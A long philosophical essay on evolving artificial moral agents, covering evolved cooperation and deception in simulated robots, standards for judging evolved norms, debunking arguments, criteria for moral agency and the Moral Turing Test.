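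Cooperation can fail even when it always earns an agent a little more than defecting, whatever its partner does. Skyrms describes such a case, a mild version of the prisoner's delight. Suppose that cooperating earns 2.1 with a cooperator and 0.1 with a defector, while defecting earns 2 and 0 respectively. In a population of one defector and ten cooperators, the defector always meets a cooperator and earns 2, while each cooperator meets the defector a tenth of the time and averages 1.9. Defecting lowers the defector's own payoff by 0.1 but lowers its partner's payoff by 2, and in a population this small, that is enough for defection to spread.

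Living near one another does not always favour kindness either. Some strains of the bacterium *E. coli* make a poison that kills other strains but not themselves, though making it means they reproduce less. In a well-stirred beaker, a few poisoners cannot take over, because they do too little damage to make up for their reduced reproduction. In a petri dish, where bacteria mostly affect those close by, a clump of poisoners can. Skyrms reports that cooperation spreads well when agents imitate others over a wider area than they interact in, and that spite spreads well when they imitate over a narrower one.

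### Cooperation with whom, and on what terms?

The best evidence for convergence concerns human societies. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation. They identified seven kinds of cooperative conduct: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess. They searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about such conduct. The judgments were uniformly positive, and most of the seven kinds appeared in most of the societies, equally often in every region. According to the University of Oxford's *About the Lab*, a later study that used software to code the records of 196 more societies supported the conclusion.

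This is strong evidence against the view that human moralities have nothing in common. It is weaker evidence about evolution in general, because all 60 societies belong to one species with the same ancestors and much the same needs, so they are not separate runs of evolution from random beginnings. Spronck and Berendsen's artificial society remained stable for thousands of rounds while its agents stole in nearly half of their actions.

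Even among human beings, agreement on the seven rules leaves much undecided. *Morality as cooperation* does not predict identical values, and *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World* expects "variation on a theme". It also reports an impression that societies ranked the seven differently. The ranking matters whenever two rules conflict, for example when a judge's brother is on trial. Curry and colleagues argue that cooperation is wrong only when it prevents some larger cooperation, as when thieves are loyal to one another while robbing a bank. By that standard, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for worker bees to kill the drones, since the hive may well cooperate more successfully without them.

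Their theory also does little to rule out unequal terms. They note that one way to solve a bargaining problem is to divide the resource in proportion to each party's power, which gives equal shares only when the parties are equally powerful. If one agent has twice the power of another, it gets two-thirds. Deference to the stronger also counts as cooperation, because it settles a dispute without a damaging fight. These may be accurate descriptions of what people have valued, but a population in which one group always takes two-thirds and the other always gives way would meet the definition.

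Cooperation by itself also does not determine who takes part. Helping one's group includes favouring it, and a society can sincerely do this at the expense of everyone outside. The problem is clearer when more than two agents bargain. Kitcher (1999), reviewing Skyrms's book, notes Skyrms's admission that he had no good account of how coalitions form. Suppose three agents divide a cake and any two of them can decide the shares. Two may agree to take half each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of them 60 per cent and keep 40, which is better for both, and the agent left out can make an offer in turn. At every stage, two agents cooperate on terms that both prefer to what they had, while the other loses out.

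Groups often hold together by punishing members who act against them, and in experiments many people will pay to punish free-riders. Skyrms observes that costly punishment is, in evolutionary terms, a form of spite, since the punisher accepts a loss to impose one. In the shared fisheries and pastures that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied, the penalties were modest and increased gradually. Societies have also burned heretics, and Skyrms supposes that the people who did so believed they were acting for the common good.

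## How to choose among evolved moralities

Burning heretics and fining people who overfish can both hold a group together, so a norm is not good just because it does this. A designer choosing among several evolved populations faces the same problem. She could keep the population that lasts longest, the one whose members fare best, or the one whose conduct people approve of. She could also put limits on whatever has evolved, or accept that no outcome is best.

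### Survival and stability

The simplest standard is that the right norms are the ones that evolve and last. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho come close to this view by treating survival as the reward that determines an objective ethic.

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the step. For example, some of the simulated Lausanne robots evolved misleading lights. To conclude that those robots ought to mislead one another, one has to add a premise such as "whatever evolves is right". That premise is itself a moral claim, and no experiment on robots could support it. It would also make both misleading and honest signalling right, because other populations in the same arena evolved honest lights.

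A defender of the standard could rank norms by how hard they are to dislodge, but that ranking would put universal defection first in a prisoner's dilemma played once between strangers, where it is the only equilibrium.

Defining "ethical" as optimal for a reward moves the extra premise into the choice of reward, which becomes a choice of ethical theory. If the reward is each robot's own food, misleading lights count as ethical, and if it is the colony's food, honest ones do. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho recognise that a reward limited to the individual yields ethical egoism, while one that covers humanity yields utilitarianism.

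Survival also favours different norms in different worlds. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Ziheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherer study, concludes that universal and reciprocal morality were the most stable and that selection strongly disfavoured selfishness. The counts in the 2025 version fit this overall, but kin-focused agents came first when food was plentiful and everyone's type was visible. A designer who relied on survival would have to recommend putting family first in that world and something else when food ran short.

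The researchers also decided how to rank agents morally before the first run. They defined an agent's moral level using the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of a circle of concern that expands from the self to kin and then to society. Selfish agents would have ranked lowest even if they had survived in all 20 runs.

Survival is more useful as a minimum test. Spronck and Berendsen's first simulated families died out when parents neglected their young. The two researchers hoped that artificial life could provide arguments for and against ethical theories. It can do so in a limited way, by showing that a population following a proposed norm would die out under stated conditions.

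### Welfare inside the simulation

Robots with misleading lights gathered less food than robots with no lights. Anyone who objects to the lights for that reason is judging by welfare. *Evolving Ethics: The New Science of Good and Evil* (2010), by Steven Mascaro, Kevin Korb, Ann Nicholson and Owen Woodberry, makes this standard explicit.

Mascaro and colleagues built a world in NetLogo, a popular program for simulating many interacting agents. *Computer Simulations of Ethics* (Lasquety-Reyes, 2023) describes how its agents move, eat, reproduce and pass on traits and behaviours. Each agent has a health level, a number that covers both physical and psychological condition. Mascaro and colleagues judged each act by its effect on total well-being, as act utilitarianism requires, and used health to measure well-being. To assess an act, they ran equal numbers of simulations in which agents could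 and could not perform it, over thousands of simulated years, then compared total health.

This method treats whether an act can evolve and whether it benefits the population as separate questions. Mascaro, Korb and Nicholson had already shown in *Suicide as an evolutionarily stable strategy* (2001) that suicide which helps others survive can be stable under selection. They used a separate, utilitarian measure to assess whether it was ethical.

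The book reports that suicide and abortion could be ethical in extreme cases, such as a drought that made food scarce, but that rape was always unethical because of the unavoidable harm to the victim.

The programmers had fixed those losses in advance. According to Lasquety-Reyes, a victim lost 70 units of health and the attacker gained 5. If a child resulted, the victim also had to invest between 110 and 590 units in it. The victim's initial loss was fourteen times the attacker's gain, so it is not surprising that the verdict was the same in every world. Mascaro and colleagues said they chose the values to approximate the real world, but Lasquety-Reyes asks why the loss should be 70 and not 100 or 150.

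He also finds it unclear whether utility and health are the same thing, and the answer determines whether preventing an attack immediately reduces the total loss. When someone prevented an attack, the victim lost 10 units of utility, and the attacker lost 15 units of utility and 60 of health. If only utility counts, the total loss is 25 units, much less than the 65 for a completed attack without a child. If health counts too, the loss is 85. Even then, prevention may reduce losses over many generations, because injured attackers probably leave fewer descendants.

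Mascaro and colleagues acknowledged that the values could evolve. If selection then produced agents that minded an attack less, the measured harm would shrink even though the attacks continued, and the welfare standard would partly turn back into a survival standard.

Some of this overlap may exist already. Lasquety-Reyes reports the result on abortion as a finding about ethics. Stocker, in a review also titled *Evolving Ethics*, reports it as a fitness benefit that appears when the food supply falls unexpectedly and offspring need a lot of care after birth. The two descriptions agree only if fitness and welfare rise together, which they probably do in this world if agents need health to survive and breed.

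The findings provide little evidence about human conduct. The simulation assumed that rape is an inherited trait that spreads because it increases the number of offspring. Stocker notes that this is one of two controversial theories, the other being that rape is a by-product of other traits. Sterner (2012), in *Agent-based computer simulation and ethics*, criticised the book for leaving out the extensive evidence on ageing, rape, suicide and abortion.

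Total health is a questionable standard even with perfect data. A population of 300 agents with 20 units each has a total of 6,000, while one of 100 agents with 50 units each has only 5,000, although everyone in the smaller population is much better off. Totals also ignore distribution. In the bargaining game, the class system with shares of two-thirds and one-third has the same total as equal division.

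Mascaro and colleagues defended act utilitarianism partly by arguing that no other ethical theory lets researchers measure simulated outcomes and call them better or worse. Lasquety-Reyes disagrees. For example, he says, researchers could simulate Kant's question of what would happen if everybody acted in a certain way by making every agent act that way. He adds that the Kantian would then be the experimenter, who is outside the simulated world. The same is true of the utilitarian version, in which the experimenter judges outcomes by total health but the agents do not try to increase it.

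### Agreement with human judgement

The designer could instead keep the population whose conduct people would approve of. Howard and Muntean's *Artificial Moral Cognition* uses a version of this idea, with an agent that learns moral patterns from records of what people did. This requires no explicit theory, but it brings back a top-down element because the standard still comes from outside the evolving population.

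This works well for obvious cases. Most people would reject the misleading lights without measuring how much food anyone lost. But the work of Curry and colleagues suggests that people agree more about which kinds of conduct are good than about what to do when two of them conflict. Records of behaviour also include bad behaviour, which a network trained on them would learn to treat as normal.

In his review of *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Danielson doubted that human ethics is the right model for robots. Human ethics treats moral agents as equals, whereas robots are expendable, so a robot cannot cite self-defence for threatening a non-combatant as a soldier may. Danielson thought our experience with dogs would be more useful for the foreseeable future. We trust dogs to follow some rules under some temptations, while their owners remain responsible.

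The designer should therefore ask people what they want from robots, which may differ from what they expect of one another. They might want a foraging robot to always give up its place at the food, although they would not demand this of a hungry person. This standard still comes from people, but it does not treat human conduct as the ideal for machines.

### Limits on an evolved agent

Wallach and Allen warned in *Moral Machines* that an agent whose moral capacities evolved in a virtual world might not make decisions well in the physical one. The hybrid approach, in which the designer lets dispositions evolve and adds rules that forbid certain actions, may offer a partial safeguard. For example, the evolved network might propose each action, and a separate program might block any action on a list of prohibitions.

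The designer then needs agreement only on what to forbid. People who disagree about whether fairness matters more than total welfare can still agree that a robot must not lead others to poison. Danielson's example is Ronald Arkin's work on lethal military robots, which relies on internationally agreed rules of war and so avoids disputes between general ethical theories.

The effect of a rule depends on when it applies. Suppose the designer blocks the blue light whenever a robot is away from the food. If she adds the rule after evolution, false signals stop, but the robots keep their other competitive dispositions. If the rule applies during evolution, robots can evolve a way around it. When Mitri and colleagues let unrelated robots compete, most evolved not to light up at the food, so a ban on misleading lights would probably lead robots to stop signalling rather than to help each other.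 The designer could require robots to light up at the food, but she would then be programming the helpful behaviour herself.

A limit can also make better conduct possible, as Spronck and Berendsen's ban on stealing occasionally did for parental care.

Some limits on a machine's behaviour are best built into its surroundings. Danielson points out that a lift is in effect a robot train that never faces a trolley problem, because its shaft keeps people off the track. Such barriers are often safer than any moral disposition, and easier to check. But neither barriers nor prohibitions determine which of the remaining moralities to prefer.

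### Accepting several moralities

Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a society or a set of values. Applying this view to evolved populations suggests that each norm is right in the populations where it prevails, and that the designer should stop trying to choose the best one.

This is sensible for some differences. Whether clones light up at the food or at the poison is mostly a matter of convention, like driving on the left or the right, because both signals are honest. The food signal did work better, however.

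But populations with different signals may meet. A robot from a population that marks food with blue light drives towards blue light. Among robots that mark poison with blue light, it would drive straight to the poison, although none of them had evolved to mislead it. Anyone who puts both kinds in the same arena has to choose a common convention.

Relativism is less helpful for judging the misleading lights, which are normal among unrelated competitors. A relativist could fairly reply that simple robots have no values that could make their conduct right, but then the designer has only her own values to judge by.

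Moral particularism, which Howard and Muntean say their model illustrates, is a different view. Particularists do without general principles, but they can hold that each case has a right answer. A particularist designer may have no formula for ranking populations and still judge that one robot should not have misled another. She would have to examine how the agents behave in many situations, which would take good judgment.

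### The debunking argument

The designer's judgment also has an evolutionary history. In 2006 the philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce separately argued that such a history raises doubts about moral beliefs. Philosophers call these evolutionary debunking arguments.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street challenges the realist view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. She argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, most people believe they have special duties to their own children, and ancestors with this attitude would have left more descendants. The realist has to explain how this influence relates to the truth about value.

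If natural selection and moral truth are unrelated, our values could match the truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist may reply that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation, because caring for one's children leads to more descendants whether or not it is a duty. She concludes that realism is mistaken and that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things.

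Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality*, asks whether moral beliefs are justified. He imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that the pill caused her belief should stop relying on that belief until she finds other evidence. Similarly, if evolution would have made us believe in moral duties whether or not there were any, we need some other reason to trust that belief. Joyce's conclusion is about what we are entitled to believe, not about what is right, so it does not cross Hume's gap.

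One reply, as an essay in Nautilus puts it, is that beliefs seen "from the inside" rest on reasons as well as causes. A person who condemns slavery can point to the suffering and the loss of freedom. Evolution also shaped our capacity for arithmetic, and nobody doubts sums for that reason. Joyce answers that believing one plus one is two helped our ancestors only because it is true, whereas a belief in duties could have helped them even if it were false. Those who defend moral reasoning can add that it has often led people against their evolved preferences, but debunkers will ask where its starting points came from.

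Another reply, from the philosopher David Enoch, starts from the claim that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection for moral beliefs that promote survival will tend to produce moral beliefs that are roughly true. Critics object that Enoch assumes a moral truth to defend our knowledge of moral truths. Realists can answer that every defence of a source of knowledge, including the senses, has to rely on some knowledge from that source.

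The Lausanne robots have no moral beliefs to debunk, so the argument applies instead to a person who treats an evolved norm as evidence of what is right. The argument is stronger when the norm evolved in robots than when it evolved in humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that evolutionary explanations of human morality often rely on controversial philosophical assumptions. With robots, researchers can change relatedness or the unit of selection, run evolution again and watch honest light signals give way to misleading ones. They therefore know that the result depends on the scoring, whatever the moral truth may be.

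Enoch's reply also works less well for evolved machines than for people. The survival of people is plausibly good, but time spent on a piece of coloured paper is not, unless somebody benefits from it. Simple robots also cannot examine their norms or give them up in response to an argument. Agents built on language models are a mixed case, because they learned from human writing and have presumably absorbed many human reasons and prejudices.

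It would be inconsistent, though, for the designer to dismiss a machine's norm because it evolved while trusting her own without question. Humans, unlike the machines, have debated and revised their moral views, but those revisions may not have removed every bias that all humans share.

### The value of a non-human viewpoint

Gudmunsen sees this shared bias as a reason to build artificial moral agents. People correct one another's errors through science and public discussion, but he argues that adding more people does not correct biases shared by the whole species. Visitors from another planet might do better, and in their absence he considers artificial agents with values of their own the best available substitute.

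His argument has two premises. The first is that a group gains an epistemic advantage, meaning better access to evidence or better use of it, when its members think in different ways. The second is that advanced artificial systems would add differences in thinking that people cannot supply, even with tools. These systems would lack human drives for status and reproduction, could have different senses and kinds of memory, and could bring all of these differences to a single decision.

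To support the premise about groups, Gudmunsen cites simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which randomly chosen problem solvers outperformed a team of the best individual solvers. The result holds only under certain conditions, including that the problem is hard and every solver is fairly good at it. He also draws on feminist philosophers of science, who argue that someone who knows a field but comes from a group it has excluded can notice assumptions that others in the field take for granted.

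Evidence from real groups is mixed. He reports a review of eighty studies of demographic diversity that found negative effects, and suggests that conflict within diverse groups often keeps them from using their advantage. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the advantage hard to test.

The argument is hard to extend to ethics because Hong and Page's solvers all use the same score to recognise a better solution, whereas people and machines that disagree about values share no such score. A different view is evidence of a truer one only if the agent that holds it is reliable.

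A calculation shows why. Suppose that people answer a certain kind of yes-or-no moral question correctly 80 per cent of the time, that a machine's errors are independent of theirs, and that the machine disagrees with them on one question. The table shows the probability that the people are right.

| How often the machine is right | Chance that the people are right, given the disagreement |
|---|---|
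| 30% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 90% | 31% |

Disagreement from a machine that is right half the time should not change people's confidence in their own moral views, and disagreement from one that is right less often should increase it. To find out how often a machine is right, we would have to test it on moral questions whose answers we already knew, and those answers would come from humans.

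Gudmunsen claims that artificial systems can add useful diversity, not that they would decide better than people. He allows that even systems that always decide worse can do this, as a child's analogies can stimulate a group of adults. The objection does not defeat this more modest claim, because a non-human agent might draw attention to something that people had overlooked, and they could then assess it on its merits without trusting the agent.

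Evolution may not be the best way to get such an agent. Gudmunsen counts freedom from biological drives as an advantage of machines, but when machines evolve, selection tends to favour whatever spreads their copies. The food-sharing robots of Waibel and colleagues evolved to help when enough of the benefit went to their own clones. A machine that favoured its relatives would be poorly placed to expose human nepotism, although people might learn from its other habits.

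### The designer's dilemma

A designer who selects agents by total health, human approval or a list of prohibitions cannot claim that the resulting morality emerged entirely from the bottom up, because she supplied the standard that the surviving agents meet. If she uses no outside standard, she can report what evolved and how long it lasted, but she has no basis for calling it good.

It seems better for the designer to supply the moral standard herself, and she gives up less than it may appear. She can decide that she wants honest robots and still use evolution to find out how a robot with thirty weights can be honest in a crowded arena, which she may have no idea how to program. Farmers bred sheepdogs in much the same way, knowing what they wanted a dog to do but not how its brain would do it. She does give up the hope of learning from evolution what she should want, but Hume's gap between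 "is" and "ought" was already a good reason not to expect that.

The drawback is greater for Gudmunsen's project. If she discards every population whose values differ from her own, she is unlikely to learn anything new about her values from the agents that remain. She could keep the populations she disagrees with running in simulation, where people can study them, and release only machines that meet her standard. But she would still need human judgment to decide which disagreements to take seriously.

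## Telling a moral agent from a well-adapted one

A designer may have kept a population of robots that reliably help one another, and approve of everything they do, yet still wonder whether they are moral agents or have merely adapted to their surroundings. Helping may well have spread because helpers left more copies of themselves. But this leaves open what makes a robot help today, so it does not establish a sceptic's claim that the robots help only for that reason.

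### Why a behaviour spread and what produces it now

A cat feeds her kittens because cats that did so left more descendants, and also because hormones and the kittens' cries prompt her to. The biologist Ernst Mayr popularised the terms "ultimate cause" for a behaviour's effect on reproduction and "proximate cause" for the mechanism inside the animal that produces it. The same ultimate cause can work through very different mechanisms. Joyce, quoted by Gudmunsen, suggests that kin selection may explain helping in both bees and chimpanzees, although "the means by which those processes achieve results are going to differ remarkably".

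In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson drew a matching distinction between two kinds of altruism, either of which can occur without the other. An act is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it raises the reproductive success of others and lowers the agent's own, so even a microbe can be an altruist. An agent is altruistic in the psychological sense if it wants another's good as an end in itself.

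| | Wants the other's good for its own sake | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Raises others' reproduction at a cost to its own | A young woman who drowns while saving strangers out of concern for them | A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder |
| Does not | A father who looks after his daughter because he loves her | A thief in Spronck and Berendsen's society |

A father's love for his child presumably spread because loving fathers had more surviving descendants, but when he sits up with a sick child he is not trying to spread his genes. Sober and Wilson argued that selection could favour direct concern for the child, because a parent who cared only about his own comfort would help only if the child's distress made him uncomfortable, and that link might fail. Critics reply that evolution might have made the link very hard to break, so the argument is suggestive at best.

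Being well adapted neither proves nor rules out that an agent is moral. A robot that shares food because its ancestors gained from sharing has a history much like that of human sympathy, so if that history alone kept the robot from being moral, humans could not be moral either.

Most experiments on evolved cooperation reveal little about the mechanisms that make an individual agent cooperate. Waibel and colleagues found the conditions under which sharing spreads, but their results fit robots that care about their companions and robots that care about nothing equally well.

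### Three sets of criteria

The designer has to look at the mechanism inside the helper and know what would make it a moral agent's mechanism. Philosophers have given very different answers to that question.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set one of the least demanding standards for moral agency. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it changes its state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, meaning that it can also change its state without one; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, roughly the set of features that an observer chooses to record. The observer then sets a threshold on those features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Floridi and Sanders call this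 "mind-less morality", since an agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility to qualify. They accept animals and organisations as moral agents on the same terms.

The philosopher John Sullins, who wrote about artificial life in 2005 and robots in 2006, set a somewhat higher standard for moral agency. A robot must be autonomous in the practical sense that nobody else directly controls it. Its helpful or harmful behaviour must look deliberate, whether or not it has intentions in any deeper sense. Its conduct must also make sense only if we assume it has a responsibility to somebody. His example was a robot nurse whose behaviour would be hard to explain without assuming it believes it has a duty to its patients.

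Gudmunsen requires much more: a moral agent must be able to respond adequately to moral reasons and to be responsible for a wide range of its actions. It responds adequately if it can take account of about as many kinds of moral reason as an ordinary adult can, and about as precisely. Responsibility requires control over one's actions and enough knowledge to foresee their relevant consequences. Both requirements concern capacities, so a chained prisoner who can do nothing is still a moral agent, as is someone who understands moral reasons but ignores them.

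The robot that shares whenever the sum of half its own store and its neighbour's need exceeds 1 shows how far these standards differ. It is interactive because it responds to a hungry neighbour. It is also autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, because its store runs down without any outside stimulus, making it less ready to share. But it is not adaptable, because its weights stay fixed for life. Its lineage did change the rules over many generations, but counting those changes would make the lineage the agent instead of the robot.

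A robot that also adjusted its weights after each exchange would qualify as a moral agent, and the threshold would determine whether it was good. Suppose its weights currently match the fixed robot's. If the threshold is that a robot with more than half a store must never refuse a neighbour whose need is above 0.75, the learner always respects it. If the observer lowers the figure to 0.7, the learner counts as evil without any change in its behaviour, because it will refuse a neighbour with a need of 0.72 when its own store is 0.52, which gives a weighted total of only 0.98.

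A robot carer might learn, stay with a sick neighbour until the neighbour recovers, go back after interruptions and make up for missed meals. Sullins could reasonably accept it as a moral agent, because an observer would struggle to describe its conduct without mentioning a responsibility. Gudmunsen would not, because the robot responds to only one kind of moral reason and would have no way to deal with a broken promise.

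| | Fixed weights | Learner | Carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sullins | No | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Gudmunsen | No | No | No |

Floridi and Sanders's criteria are useful for identifying sources of harm without a theory of mind, but much less useful to designers, because nearly every well-adapted agent that learns meets them. A spam filter that tidies its folders overnight, learns from corrections and never deletes an important message would count as a morally good agent under these criteria. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, treat the same three properties as criteria for basic agency only, which seems a better use for them, and give a bacterium navigating its surroundings as an example.

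*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, objects that a system may look like a moral agent to its user while its designer can see that it follows a fixed table of rules. The reply concludes that such a system is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its actions. The robot with fixed weights fits this description, except that nobody wrote its rules.

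Some of the disagreement is about which kind of moral agency is at issue. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, whom others can properly hold responsible. An evolved robot might conceivably become a deontic agent without becoming a responsible one. But Semler requires even a deontic moral agent to act intentionally and respond to moral reasons, and argues that current AI systems lack the mental states needed for intentional action. A robot controlled by only two weights is unlikely to have them either.

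### Bees, chimpanzees and humans

Gudmunsen's standard has the advantage of allowing agents to fall short to different degrees. He measures moral responsiveness by range, the variety of moral reasons an agent can respond to, and by precision. Someone who considers the interests of each of a country's 50 million inhabitants responds more precisely than someone who considers only the country's general interest. Their range is the same because the reasons are all of one kind.

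He uses these measures to rank evolved capacities. Bees have biological capacities, which are fixed impulses that benefit others. A worker shares food and defends the hive, but she cannot adapt to an unfamiliar moral situation or hold back when her sacrifice would be pointless.

Chimpanzees also have psychological capacities. They respond to cheating with something like anger and to injuries with something like sympathy, and these reactions depend on who did what to whom. They have some grasp of what others want, which lets them help or obstruct one another on purpose. They can also be torn between desires, and can look reluctant in a way that bees never do. Gudmunsen cites Kitcher's example of a chimpanzee holding a leafy branch who hesitates beside an ally, then thrusts a small bunch of leaves towards him with a stiff arm and an averted face.

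Humans also have conceptual capacities, which let them respond to reasons their feelings would not have made them notice. Someone might accept that wellbeing is worth promoting, that anything with interests can fare well or badly, and that fish have interests. She can then conclude that she has some duty to fish, even if she feels nothing for them. Concepts also let her follow a rule when her sympathy is weak, and understand why it would be wrong to cut off a hospital's electricity to keep the lights on in a mansion. They can also mislead her, as when she feels guilty but has done nothing wrong.

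The Lausanne robots and the programs in Avida belong at the bottom of this ladder or below it. Gudmunsen thinks the Avida programs that helped their kin do not match even the simplest animal morality, partly because their designers controlled so much of what they could become. He still expects sufficiently rich simulated worlds to produce biological and then psychological capacities, because he believes game theory proves that cooperation is advantageous wherever evolution operates. That claim is too strong, since defection and theft can easily win. His caution about the top of the ladder is better founded, since conceptual language has evolved only once on Earth.

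The bottom rung is also open to question. Honeybees release an alarm scent when they sting, and the scent alone can provoke other bees to attack. An observer could describe those bees as responding to a danger to the hive, which sounds like a moral reason, or as responding to a smell. Since Gudmunsen defines moral reasons partly by how people would naturally describe them, whether the bees respond to moral reasons depends heavily on the observer's description. People rely on cues too, but a person who learns that the smoke alarm is faulty stops running out of the building when it sounds, because her concern was fire.

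The philosopher Christine Korsgaard sets a much higher standard for moral agency. In a 2006 reply to the primatologist Frans de Waal, who sees the beginnings of morality in apes, she accepted that animals can act on purposes and may act from affection. But she argued that they cannot consider a purpose and ask whether they ought to act on it. People are aware of what moves them and can approve or reject it, and she locates morality in this capacity for self-government. On her view, sympathy alone, however strong, is not even a small degree of morality.

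Gudmunsen regards part of this dispute as verbal, since anyone who reserves "moral" for the human level will find nothing moral below it. But the disagreement about creatures that reliably act from sympathy and cannot question it is substantive. Gudmunsen imagines a person without language or concepts who acts entirely on refined sympathetic emotion, and thinks this person can respond to moral reasons. Korsgaard's view fits the worry about evolved agents better, because a merely adapted helper seems to lack the ability to reject an inherited impulse. However, kind people seldom visibly meet the standard it sets. Someone who pulls a child out of the road does not first examine her motives, and by this standard she differs from an animal with the same reflex only because she could examine them on another occasion.

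### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Neither Korsgaard's argument nor the ladder settles whether a moral agent must have experiences. Many philosophers think phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, is essential to moral agency. Kenneth Himma gave two arguments for this view in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009). The first is that moral agents are accountable, that accountability involves reward and punishment, and that nobody can reward or punish something that feels nothing. The second is that deliberation about right and wrong requires conscious reasoning.

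Carissa Véliz bases her argument on philosophical zombies, imaginary duplicates of human beings that behave exactly as we do but feel nothing. A zombie could harm people, but Véliz thinks it could not value anything and so could not act for moral reasons. If she is right, a population could evolve to behave flawlessly without containing any moral agents.

Critics usually object that experience cannot be among the conditions we apply for moral agency, because we praise and blame one another without access to anyone else's experience. But we do seem to know that other people are conscious, because they resemble us in behaviour, brains and ancestry. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the objection to non-humans. Experts still disagree about whether fish feel pain, and he argues that if we cannot know which non-humans are conscious, our judgments about their moral agency cannot depend on consciousness.

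Defenders can answer that a condition may hold even if nobody can check it, just as water is H₂O whether or not anyone can test a particular glass. Gudmunsen replies with an imaginary planet where half of the watery liquid is H₂O, the other half has a different composition, and no one can ever tell them apart. He thinks the inhabitants' word "water" would surely cover both liquids, and concludes that the conditions for using a concept depend on what its users can know.

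The reply works only if the difference can never be detected. A law can make intention a condition of murder even though juries sometimes cannot establish what a defendant intended, because in other cases they can. Disagreement about fish shows that animal consciousness is hard to detect now, but not that it will always be undetectable, and everyone has at least one clear example of consciousness to work from, their own. Gudmunsen has a stronger case against the zombie example, since the feeling that a zombie cannot be a moral agent may just express the theory it is meant to support.

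Recent work leans towards dropping the requirement that moral agents be conscious, while still giving consciousness some moral importance. Semler argues that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness, but that a moral agent without it could not fill certain roles in the moral community. Formosa and colleagues allow that future machines might achieve a limited moral agency without consciousness. They also think that only conscious beings can be moral patients, meaning beings that others can wrong, so people could not wrong such a machine even though it could wrong them.

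Himma's strongest argument concerns punishment. Selection removes a robot that scores poorly, but if the robot feels nothing, removing it is no more a punishment than scrapping a car. People who think that blame has to hurt will still require a moral agent to be able to feel, while those who think that a responsible agent need only understand a complaint, answer it and change its conduct can drop that requirement. The choice makes little difference for the agents that researchers have actually evolved, because they cannot answer a complaint either.

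### The Moral Turing Test

Semler opens with TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and gets on well with people. Before TJ can roam freely, a group of philosophers must determine whether TJ is a moral agent. They can observe TJ's behaviour, but might later learn that TJ's brain consists of gummy worms, or that shrunken humans have been operating TJ from a tiny control room. The designer of evolved robots is better placed to judge, since she knows their ancestry and can inspect their insides.

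In 2000 Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test, which relies on conversation alone. As in Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine, but the conversation is about ethics. Allen and his colleagues recognised, according to DeBaets (2014) in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, that comparing machines directly with people might not be enough, because people often act immorally and we may not accept the same conduct from machines. A machine could fail because its answers were conspicuously better than a person's, or pass because it shared human faults.

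The test is also poor at detecting imitation. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent is a genuine moral agent and not a skilled mimic. If genuine moral agents pass 90 per cent of the time and mimics 85 per cent, a pass raises her estimate only to 10.5 per cent. If mimics passed just 10 per cent of the time, a pass would raise it to 50 per cent. A test is worth running only if the two kinds of agent would probably respond differently.

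The Lausanne robots cannot take the Moral Turing Test because they cannot hold a conversation. Agents built on language models can, but they are trained on human writing, so one that only imitates moral judgment must pass often. It is unclear whether anyone has tried the test on agents whose dispositions evolved.

DeBaets's own definition points to something easier to test. She calls an agent moral if it has "a non-accidental orientation toward the good", meaning that it intends to do good and does not merely happen to do so while aiming at something else. She also thinks that machines will not develop this orientation unless somebody designs them to. Evolution seems to have produced it in humans without a designer, so this claim needs more support. The definition is still useful, because an experimenter can change the circumstances and see whether an agent's help follows the good or something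 that used to accompany it.

### Experiments on agents that have stopped evolving

For such an experiment, the designer should copy an evolved agent and stop selection. If the population keeps evolving, it will adapt to the test, and she will learn what spreads under the new conditions. If the agent normally learns, it should keep learning during the test.

A researcher might begin by separating an act's effect on others from its effect on the agent's own fitness. In the world where the agents evolved, neighbours in need may usually have repaid a gift, and an agent that injured a neighbour may usually have lost a partner. The researcher can introduce starving neighbours that never repay, well-fed neighbours that always do, and food that an agent can reach only by injuring a neighbour it will never meet again. An agent that feeds the starving neighbours and does not injure anyone to get food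 is responding to something other than its own advantage.

Passing the test is weak evidence of morality if the agent could not have detected that repayment had stopped. The sharing robot would feed its starving neighbours whenever it could, because its only inputs are its own store and its neighbour's need, and it cannot recognise a neighbour that doesn't repay. Failure is not conclusive either, because decent people also give less to someone who never gives anything back. The designer should therefore check whether need still influences the agent's giving once repayment has stopped.

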